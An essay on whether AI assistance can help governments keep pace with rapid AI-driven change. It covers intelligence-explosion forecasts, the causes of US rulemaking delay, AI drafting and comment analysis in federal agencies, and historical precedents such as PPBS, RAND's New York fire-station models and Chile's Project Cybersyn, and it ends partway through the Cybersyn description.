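# AI assistance for governments trying to keep pace with AI-driven change

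## Why AI may outpace governments, and what help is proposed

Governments have used computers for decades to collect taxes, pay benefits and supervise banks. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now also help with the reading, analysing, drafting and judging that officials have always done themselves. Some researchers think governments will need a great deal of this help, because AI may also speed up the events they have to deal with. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technical progress in about ten years, while the institutions that must respond keep roughly their old speed. They write for Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.

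A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write drafts and analyse material in ordinary language; ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other aims. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. Many writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop behind it, in which each system helps to build a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish the intelligence explosion from the "technology explosion" that they expect to follow in other fields and to cause most of the new problems for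 governments.

### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine every discovery, invention and political movement from 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty former colonies write constitutions in one year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different, and riskier.

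If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would just happen faster. Problems arise because human thought, learning and negotiation do not speed up, and neither do institutions with fixed calendars. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology therefore advances at its real historical pace, but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

They base this expected speed-up on a calculation of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the work the same chips can do at a given level of ability grows about 10 times a year and the stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little research. But they think AI systems will likely match human researchers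 collectively within two decades, and the total would then start to grow at something like the AI rate.

The projection converts research effort into progress using a model from growth economics with two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In this model, a century of progress in a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort, or about one doubling a year. The conservative scenario assumes that developers can no longer enlarge training runs and that AI does not enter a loop of self-improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.

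Much of the argument's force comes from that margin. The estimate allows for laboratory experiments, drug trials and equipment, which more thinking cannot speed up, by assuming that the required effort is ten times larger, and it still leaves room to spare. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and if experiments limit the pace of progress, no amount of thinking can make up for them. The paper's answer to this objection is that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a decade without any in particle physics. This may save the claim about a century of progress, but it gives less support to the claim about governments, since a hundred years of mathematics would give a health or defence ministry much less to do than the hundred years that produced antibiotics and nuclear weapons.

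Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024), a list of research projects on governance during explosive growth, starts from economic output. If world output doubled in one year, growth would be about 30 times faster than now, and a few years might bring as much new technology as a normal century. Finnveden thinks present methods of governance can already barely keep up with technology.

### The argument for AI help

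To get from this picture to the conclusion that governments should use AI to keep pace takes five premises.

1. AI will bring governments problems faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, among others, new bioweapons, drone swarms, AI-assisted seizures of power and disputes over the legal status of digital minds.
2. Governments are slow largely because they lack cognitive labour: the reading, analysis, drafting and judgement that officials do, as distinct from legal authority, consent and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this only in part. They expect even superintelligent advisers to run up against the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions, and legal procedure adds delays of its own.
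3. AI can supply that labour. Finnveden, in Forethought's companion *Project ideas* on epistemics (2024), a list about helping people to reach accurate beliefs, expects advanced AI to make high-quality cognitive labour much cheaper, and so to allow far more thorough investigation of difficult questions.
4. Governments can rely on that labour without losing control of their decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, sees a danger here: as officials hand more decisions to algorithms, it becomes harder to say who answers for them.
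5. The help can arrive in time. Finnveden finds it unclear whether AI will be able to analyse the new problems before or after it has the abilities that cause them. Governments may also adopt good tools late, and in *What's important in AI for epistemics* he wants researchers to show them soon what AI advice can do, so that they start to prepare.

People who agree that AI may outpace governments could still prefer to slow the change down. Finnveden suggests a worldwide cap on technological and economic growth, at perhaps five times the pace of 2023. He notes that rival states would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to it, which is still an open problem. He also suggests a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, drawn from nations in proportion to population, to decide how the world should go through an intelligence explosion. Its first round would last a year, during which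 a world running at ten times its normal speed would go through ten years' worth of events.

### How fast will AI change society?

Researchers disagree about how fast AI will change the world. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk written jointly by the two sides, sets out both expectations. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-author on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with a sharp acceleration around the time AI systems automate AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth of the kind that earlier innovations brought.

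Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a new capability by putting it into a product, which can now happen almost overnight. The capability diffuses only as people learn to use it and as organisations, laws and habits change around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint work, Narayanan argues that something slows progress at every stage. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for legal work, which differs from answering exam questions. Users need time to learn the technology, and firms have to reorganise, as factories did for electricity. He expects the transformative effects to take decades.

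The figures behind this view are striking but getting old. Narayanan contrasts the claim that 40 per cent of US adults use generative AI with an estimate that it accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users turned to them on any given day. They add that this use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, with software that picks the model for the user. A product change therefore overcame at least one barrier that had looked like slow human habit. Their example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, is better evidence of lasting delay. It also shows a public service falling behind, which is consistent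 with the first premise.

The newer evidence for rapid change comes mostly from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on that report, Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding agent, and code output per person is eight times its earlier level. In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its research team uses coding agents (Willison, 2026). *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems join it.

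These are the companies' own numbers, and the volume of code is a poor measure of discovery. Anthropic's view, as summarised in *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, is that AI systems execute research well but still fall short at choosing which problems matter. Others doubt that the loop will run as smoothly as the word "explosion" implies. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that destabilising changes are coming within a few years, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential because each addition of agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points to obstacles outside the laboratory, such as court cases, compliance, old software and political resistance. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) objects to treating human institutions as impurities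 that advanced AI will dissolve.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no improvement in a system's technical design can remove such outside obstacles. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore relevant to the main weakness Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but don't yet settle the question. Meanwhile, worry has spread well beyond the AI companies. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement of 13 July 2026 signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement is evidence of expert opinion, and only indirect evidence of the speed of AI-driven change.

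Slow diffusion would protect governments from some problems much better than from others. Mass unemployment can happen only after many employers change how they work, but a cheap and very destructive weapon needs few users. Finnveden worries that once enough people can obtain one, the small fraction willing to use it will be enough to cause great harm. Even ordinary deployment makes work for officials. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that expensive computers and slow early connections gave people years to get used to the internet, whereas everyone now has to decide about each new AI capability as soon as it appears. They also think the social effects of AI are hard to foresee, and want institutions that can adapt quickly. A moderate version of the premise, that governments will face more frequent and less predictable demands, is plausible whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. The tenfold version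 requires AI to match human researchers across the board and the results to leave the laboratory quickly, and neither has happened yet.

### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can find information for government officials, advise them, draft something for their approval, or decide and act in their place. Rulemaking in the US shows how these uses differ. An agency that wants to make a binding regulation usually publishes a proposal, invites public comments and answers the significant ones before it issues the final text. Suppose an agency proposes a new limit on a pollutant in drinking water and receives 50,000 comments.

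If the AI only finds information, it groups the comments by topic, removes duplicates and picks out those with technical evidence. Staff then read and weigh the comments. If it advises, it also tells staff that small water companies are right about the deadline and recommends a longer one. If it drafts for approval, it writes the agency's replies and the amended rule, which an official corrects and signs. If it decides and acts, it determines which objections succeed and publishes the replies and final rule without needing anyone's signature.

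The scale measures who makes the decision, not how independently the software works. An AI agent may search archives for hours without supervision and still only find information. A tool's place on the scale can also change in use. If sorting software drops a sound objection, nobody at the agency weighs it, so a search tool has in effect made a decision. An official who signs 4,000 replies in one afternoon has approved them in form only. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that algorithms explain their advice to a human official, who must formally approve any high-stakes outcome. That approval means little unless the official has time to think, but AI help is supposed to save officials time.

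### The kinds of help on offer

MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI policy advisers that design better regulations and identify old ones worth repealing, and AI tutors that keep politicians informed. They also expect AI social scientists to predict a policy's effects before a government adopts it. Finnveden prioritizes forecasting, partly because developers can test it by training a model only on material from before a certain date and scoring its predictions about later events. He also foresees strong incentives to let AI systems draft proposals, negotiate and persuade, and would like governments to make that transition deliberately.

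He also proposes using AI to gather and combine many people's preferences, building on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. During an intelligence explosion, such a tool could quickly show what different constitutional arrangements would recommend, and leaders would find it harder to dismiss the results. Some older kinds of software could help too. Governments can publish legal rules in a form that computers execute, and financial regulators can use programs to monitor the firms they oversee. AI agents could take over whole tasks from officials, such as handling an application from start to finish.

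Forethought has also proposed "scenario planning on tap", in which AI would write descriptions of possible futures whenever a decision-maker wants them. Planning teams now write these by hand. One reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, who had experience with such exercises, objected that the main benefit usually comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future for a while, rather than from the finished document. Leaders who leave that thinking to a machine may lose the skill.

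## What limits how fast governments act

According to the second premise, governments are slow largely because they are short of cognitive labour. The agency in the earlier example wants a stricter limit on a pollutant in drinking water. Its scientists have to read the health studies, and its economists and lawyers have to write up the costs and legal grounds, all of which is cognitive labour. The agency must then wait while the public comments and the White House reviews the text. Meanwhile, water companies, towns and health campaigners bargain over the limit, and several of them can delay it by lobbying or suing. Once the rule is in place, waterworks still have to buy and install filters. AI could do much of the reading and writing, but it can't shorten a legal waiting period, settle a dispute over who pays, or install equipment.

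These four causes of delay overlap. During a White House review, for example, the agency waits, the reviewers read and other departments can bargain. Official figures record how long each stage lasts, so they give only a rough idea of what causes the delay.

### From idea to court

The consumer group Public Citizen has measured how long US rules take, starting from when they first appear in the public agenda where agencies announce planned rules. Economically significant rules, which need a cost-benefit analysis, took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a summary of the study on the law blog Legal Planet. Some agencies first publish an advance notice, which asks for reactions before there is a proposal. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that significant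 rules with this extra step took 4.4 years on average, and 4.7 years if the agency also had to study the effects on small businesses. The extra step may not cause the delay, because, as Legal Planet points out, agencies may use it mostly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 16 rules took an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In a letter to the White House about these results, Towns (2009), a member of Congress, noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission took about one year, the EPA five and a half and the Food and Drug Administration seven. The commission was also the only agency in the group whose rules did not need White House review. This is consistent with the review causing much of the delay,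 but a single agency is not enough to establish that, and financial rules may be easier to write than drug rules.

The White House normally reviews a significant rule twice, once before the agency publishes its proposal and again before it issues the final text. According to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*, the formal review typically takes 60 days, and 120 or more in some cases. Agencies also spend time beforehand trying to avoid White House criticism.

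Between the two reviews, the agency collects comments, answers the significant ones and revises its text. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of 401 days from proposal to final rule. The EPA's air office typically needs 2.5 years and the agency that runs Medicare just over one, and Cato concludes that only certain agencies have a serious problem with delay. Cato counts from the proposal, while Public Citizen counts from the agenda, and the difference between their figures suggests that roughly 17 months pass before the public sees a proposal. This estimate is crude because the samples differ and one figure is a median and the other a mean.

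Opponents can then sue. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the legal policy group Governing for Impact, explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that judges may set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and that in practice they often check its justification closely for factual and logical errors. The averages above don't include time in court. In the decades before 1985, the gap between an agency's action and the court's review often stretched to years, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law article about AI and US agencies.

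Implementation can fail even when everybody has agreed. Caputo's examples include the breakdown of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and the search during the COVID-19 pandemic for programmers who still knew COBOL, an old language that many unemployment systems used. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and its auditors still find that projects too often fail or overrun.

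Congress can remove some of the waiting. In another review, GAO looked at 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. For 84 of them, the agency cited a statute that allowed or required the shortcut, fixed the rule's content, or set a deadline too tight for a proposal. Without a proposal, the public could not comment before a rule was issued, and agencies that invited comments afterwards did not always answer them. Ordering an agency to hurry works less well. *Aviation Rulemaking*, a GAO report, found that the Federal Aviation Administration met Congress's requirements in half or fewer of its rulemakings.

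### How much time faster analysis would save

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program can run when engineers speed up only part of its work. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes k times faster, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a rule takes 36 months, of which 20 are analysis and drafting, so p is about 0.56. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times faster, they take 2 months and the whole rule takes 18, which is twice as fast as before. If AI did that work instantly, the rule would still take 16 months, which is 2.25 times as fast as before. Speeding up the analysis and drafting by more than a factor of ten can therefore save at most two more months.

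To keep pace with a century of change in a decade, the agency would have to finish its 36-month rule in 3.6 months. Even if AI made analysis and drafting instant, the agency could do this only if those tasks had taken at least 90 per cent of the original time. Two White House reviews of 60 days each would by themselves take longer than 3.6 months.

The 20 months are only an illustration. Real values of p are hard to find, partly because agencies did not track the resources that went into each rule, according to a GAO finding that Towns reports. The share is probably high for a technical rule that nobody opposes and low for a fight over who bears a large cost. In an extreme case, the US workplace safety agency took more than 19 years to finish its rule on silica dust, according to *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health magazine article on Public Citizen's research. Reading and writing are unlikely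 to have filled most of that time.

An agency that can't finish one rule quickly may still be able to work on many at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which applies the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to people working with AI, mentions the classic reply to that law, which is to use the extra capacity to do more work in the same time. If ten new chemicals need limits, an agency with AI might prepare ten proposals side by side and publish them all after 18 months. This helps a government that faces many separate problems, as long as White House reviewers and the courts can handle the larger number of proposals. It doesn't help a government that has to respond to one emergency within weeks.

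### Could cheaper understanding shorten the procedure?

Amdahl's formula treats the other 16 months as fixed, but Caputo thinks they result partly from the same scarcity of cognitive labour among the people who oversee agencies. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which a government needs experts to handle complex problems, but judges, legislators and the public can't easily follow the experts' work and so can't tell whether it is done well.

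The procedures that American agencies must follow have accumulated since the railway era. Massachusetts set up the first commission of railway specialists in 1869. Two years later a train crash near Boston killed 29 people, and investigators found that the company had broken no law. Other states set up commissions too, and in 1887 Congress created a national one, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Judges could not tell whether its railway rates were right, so they checked whether it had gathered evidence, heard the parties and given reasons. The welfare and economic agencies of the 1930s and the computer-modelled pollution rules of the 1970s added more procedure without replacing the old. During deliberations on a pollution case in 1984, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

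Caputo calls the accumulated burden of delay and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax". His example is the EPA's revised air standard for PM2.5, fine particles that reach deep into the lungs. The agency took three years to change one number. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

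If AI made such material easy to understand, overseers could question the decision itself and rely less on procedure. Caputo imagines software that explains a proposal to residents, links to the underlying evidence, and helps them turn a worry into an objection that the agency has to address. It would also group comments by issue so that agency staff could answer each issue once. Congressional staff could ask AI which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the result changes without them. He also proposes new documentation and audit duties for the government's own AI. On this view, AI would shorten the 16-month period as well as the 20-month one.

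The argument is much weaker for delays that come from conflicts of interest. One way to identify these delays is to ask whether they would persist if everybody understood the proposal perfectly. A company that must pay for new filters gains from each year without the rule, however well it understands the science. Caputo's own account includes many examples. Well-funded groups file comments attacking the weakest assumptions in an agency's analysis, mainly to prepare a lawsuit, and agencies respond by negotiating with likely opponents in advance and documenting everything. Firms that sell tax software have lobbied against simpler tax filing. AI would help these groups too, since a challenger can use a model to search a 200-page preamble for mistakes as easily as a judge can use one to understand it.

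Caputo can still reasonably reply that obstructive lawsuits succeed partly because judges can't tell a serious scientific objection from a trivial one, so they ask whether the agency answered it. A judge who could see that the objection was trivial would have less reason to strike the rule down. The conflict would remain, but delay would be a less effective tactic. But courts or Congress would have to change the legal tests, and the groups that profit from delay would resist. Caputo describes how they have defended existing procedures against earlier reforms. And when the internet made public records far easier to obtain, rulemaking did not get noticeably simpler.

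He also accepts that some choices need more than understanding. AI can help most with routine decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and somewhat less with technical rules. It should not decide how much economic disruption cleaner air is worth, because only democratic institutions can make that choice legitimately. For the PM2.5 rule, AI might have shortened the work on the particles' health effects, but the argument over how much protection was worth paying for would have continued.

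### Drafting and repealing rules with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to meeting notes. He told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to a text ready for White House review in 30 days. Staff recalled a presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

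At the demonstration, Gemini turned a few keywords into a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch such gaps.

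Thirty days would be a real gain if the usual wait before a proposal is anywhere near 17 months. But the White House reviews and the comment process would still follow, and an error in the draft could lead a court to strike down the whole rule. ProPublica knew of one rule that the department had drafted with AI, an aviation rule it had not yet published. The uses reported by August were more modest. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes AI agents at the Transportation Department that sort public comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a similar tool to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule.

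The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked presentation from 2025. Software would draft the documents and lawyers would edit them. But repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one, and the agency has to give adequate reasons for changing its mind. By February 2026 Ascher was writing about DOGE's hopes in the past tense. The Treasury is still pursuing the idea and has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the documents. None of these accounts describes a finished rule or repeal that AI drafting had sped up.

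### The cost of checking

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies should not use AI output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule complies with one court decision by reading that decision. To check a conclusion that the rule complies with every relevant decision, the lawyer has to search the case law for anything the model missed, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

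Courts can strike down a rule for either an error or an omission, but omissions are harder for reviewers to find. A reviewer knows where to look for a false citation, but nothing on the page shows that an argument is missing. Ascher is therefore unsure about using AI to summarize public comments, since one overlooked objection may be enough to get the rule struck down. He suggests that agencies run the software on old rulemakings and compare its summaries with the ones their staff wrote, or check it against a sample of comments that staff consider important. He also wants agencies to produce no more AI text than their staff have time to review, which conflicts with Zerzan's wish to be "flooding the zone."

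Caputo is more hopeful, arguing that checking generally takes less effort than producing and that one audit of an AI system can cover many decisions. He accepts that his proposal fails if the effort of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems. Liang makes a similar assumption about human work with AI, that people must specify, check and correct in proportion to the size of the task. In his simulations, a much more capable AI agent cut human effort per unit of work from 0.84 to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this scaling follows from his assumptions, so the simulations can't settle the dispute. He thinks AI that learns during a task is the development most likely to change that scaling.

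If staff need six months to verify what AI wrote in two, the 36-month rule in the earlier calculation takes 24 months, and the saving falls from 18 months to 12. Checking reduces the saving least where software can do it, as with arithmetic or cross-references, and most where a reviewer has to read everything again.

### AI-written comments

Companies, campaigners and citizens can use language models to write comments too, and each comment adds to what the agency must read. Caputo writes that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings, but his source is a commentary from January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and is better evidence that people were worried about a flood than that one was happening. Mass campaigns were also possible without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them copies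 of a template.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and uses language models to trace what agencies did with them. About 30 per cent of the commenters brought specialised knowledge. When agencies rewrote provisions, they adopted commenters' wording in 11 to 26 per cent of the cases examined, although human checkers confirmed only 80 per cent of a sample of these. An agency that saved time by reading comments less carefully would therefore lose information it has often used.

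The researchers also built DOCKETBench, a test that compares models' comments on 558 proposed rules with what people wrote. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a human claim. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on fewer than half. Five per cent of the claims made by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of human claims. Most models agreed most often with commenters from government and least often with labour unions, and telling a model to write as a member of a particular group hardly changed this. A claim that no person made can still be correct, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But an agency that had used these models to predict the public's reaction would have got a reassuring and rather misleading answer.

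AI-written comments could also make older sorting methods less useful. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments by the text they share, which works well when thousands of people send the same letter. This method would probably miss a campaign that uses a model to word each letter differently. The agency would then need software that compares arguments rather than wording, and its staff would have to check that the software had not grouped a new objection with old ones.

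## Computers as aids to government before language models

Governments used machines for clerical work well before they used them for advice. In the 1930s, Caputo recounts, the US Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months. From about 1960, analysts used computers to try to help governments choose weapons, place fire stations and even run a national economy. These attempts were early tests of whether easier calculation makes government wiser or faster, although the computers worked with numbers and could not read or draft documents as language models can.

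### Systems analysis and the federal budget

Systems analysis was developed at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank that began with research for the US Air Force. The analyst starts from an objective, lists several ways to reach it, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and picks the one that offers the best value. For example, the objective might be to have missiles left after a surprise attack. In this invented case, a billion dollars buys either 100 missiles on land, of which 40 would survive, or 60 on submarines, of which 55 would survive. Each surviving missile costs $25 million on land and about $18 million at sea, so the submarines are the better buy despite carrying fewer missiles.

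In 1961 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and his comptroller Charles Hitch built cost comparisons into the Pentagon's budget through the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). According to *Financing the Fight* (Hale, 2021), officials began with a defense plan, identified different ways to meet its requirements and chose those that did so at the lowest cost. They also looked at all the forces with the same mission together, whichever service owned them. Few of the techniques were new, as Paul Hammond of RAND conceded in *A Functional Analysis of Defense Department Decision-Making in the McNamara Administration*.

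In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson extended the Pentagon's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) to civilian agencies. The agencies had to define their main objectives, analyse ways of pursuing them, and plan spending several years ahead, according to Held (1966), in *PPBS comes to Washington*. They had less than a year to learn the system before using it for their budget requests by May 1966. Gorham (1967), in *PPBS*, noted from his own experience of running the system that some people imagined "cost-benefiters" with computers were taking over the government's decisions. In 1971 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to use the system, but the Pentagon continued to use it.

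A likely reason for the difference is that the Pentagon could often agree on what it wanted from a weapon, whereas people disagree about what a school or welfare programme is for. In *PPBS*, written while the system was still new, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) distinguished "pure efficiency", which means reaching a given objective as cheaply as possible, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. An analyst who changes the objective is making a choice that voters might expect politicians to make.

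A decade later Wildavsky added two objections, which Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes. He argued that people cannot relate causes to consequences in every important area of policy. He also argued that budgeting by objective makes mistakes harder to correct, because a government can hardly drop an objective without dropping the organisation funded to pursue it, whereas a traditional budget for staff and supplies is easier to trim. AI might weaken the first objection, since it could trace far more causes and consequences than a 1960s budget office could, but it would not make a programme easier to close.

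The sociologist Ida Hoos attacked the transfer of these methods from weapons to social problems in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). She thought analysts gave weight to whatever they could count and presented the result as objective. Harry Havens, who had spent ten years in the budget office, was less critical. His *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) described a cycle in which officials oversell a technique, become disillusioned, and then forget what it accomplished. One lasting result was the policy analysis office, which advises the head of a department. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* traces such offices back to the Pentagon's experiment.

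### New York's fire stations

New York City gave RAND a narrower problem. Fire alarms in the city rose from 116,000 a year in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources hardly grew. Some fire companies, the crews that each run one engine or ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year. In 1968 the city and RAND set up a joint institute. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes its work on fires. Kolesar was on the team, so this is an insider's account.

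The researchers rode with the crews, spent months cleaning up punch-card records that nobody had analysed, and wrote a simulation of firefighting in which they could test policies too dangerous to try in the street. The work that most influenced the city was much simpler. It rested on a formula for the average distance D between a fire and the nearest available company:

D = k √(A / (N − b))

The average trip to a fire is roughly proportional to the square root of the district's area divided by the number of free fire companies. If all companies are free, closing one of 16 lengthens the average trip by about 3 per cent, while closing one of four in a district of the same size lengthens it by about 15 per cent. An official who wants to save money with the least effect on response times will therefore close a company in a district that has many, which in New York meant a district with many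 fires.

In November 1972 New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project's own article. More cuts followed as the city ran out of money. From 1975 officials also used a siting model that used the location of every alarm box to estimate how closing a particular station would change travel times. Green and Kolesar write that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. They report savings of $5 million a year by 1974, from a project that cost $500,000 a year. Firefighters and residents sued, and the analysis helped the city win.

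*Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) gives the harshest account of the models. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study disease in cities, obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. They criticize the data, for which the team timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them an engine. They also object that the models counted only the time to reach the alarm box, although getting water onto a fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement.

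Other complaints concern the formula's inputs. If ten of the 16 companies in the busy district are out on calls, closing one lengthens the average trip by almost 10 per cent, about three times the earlier figure. So b, the number of companies out on calls, matters a great deal in the neighbourhoods that burned most. The Wallaces say RAND assumed b instead of calculating it from fire records. The analysts assumed that the department sent two engines to each alarm when it was sending three, which would have made companies look more available than they were. They also sorted neighbourhoods into seven hazard classes, and a neighbourhood with quicker responses than others in its class could lose a company. The classes were so broad that they grouped areas with quite different buildings and fire risks.

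Using response time as the measure of success was a problem that better data would not have fixed. Thomson (2012), writing in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, quotes the RAND team admitting that it presumed shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". According to the Wallaces, one of the analysts, Ed Ignall, proposed in an internal memo to compare distances with recorded fire damage. The closures went ahead without such a test. Thomson found the same pattern much later. Of 26 companies that the city closed or planned to close in 2003 and 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

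Researchers disagree about how much the closures contributed to the destruction of the Bronx. The borough lost around 100,000 homes to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, and the Wallaces hold RAND's advice largely responsible. The historian Bench Ansfield blames landlords who burned their buildings for the insurance money. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a 2026 review of Ansfield's book in Metropolitics, reports that fires hardly touched public housing, where nobody could collect a payout. This is strong evidence that landlords were responsible for many of the fires, though public housing was also harder to burn. It doesn't show how far fires spread before more distant crews arrived.

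The department's defenders also have a case. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a partisan defence of the fire chief John O'Hagan, points out that RAND was not present when the department made its decisions. Wolfe counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx from 1965 to 1977, but that period includes companies opened before the closures began. Wolfe also cites a study that found no rise in deaths per fire, but it covers 1967 to 1972 and ends just as the closures started.

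The city did not follow all of the analysts' advice. They noticed that the same number of fire companies was on duty around the clock, although alarms peaked in the evening, and proposed several ways to match staffing to demand. The firefighters' union defeated them all. The city adopted the analysis when it supported cuts that the mayor wanted and dropped it when it threatened a powerful union. Poor neighbourhoods had less power than the union to resist. A more accurate model might have changed which stations closed, but its use would have been subject to the same political pressures.

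### A network for a national economy

Project Cybersyn was meant to help Chile's government manage hundreds of companies at once. After Salvador Allende became president in 1970, his socialist government nationalised much of the country's industry but had too few experienced managers to run it. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer's team started work in late 1971 on a system with four parts.

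- A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over wires, connected factories with the capital, Santiago. Factories were to report output, stocks and absences every day.
- Cyberstride, a set of statistical programs, compared the reports with the expected range and flagged unusual changes. A factory had a set time to fix a problem before the warning went to the next level of management.
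- CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy, was supposed to let officials try out a policy before they adopted it.
- The operations room had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, which officials would use to call up charts on the walls. Designers drew many of the charts by hand.

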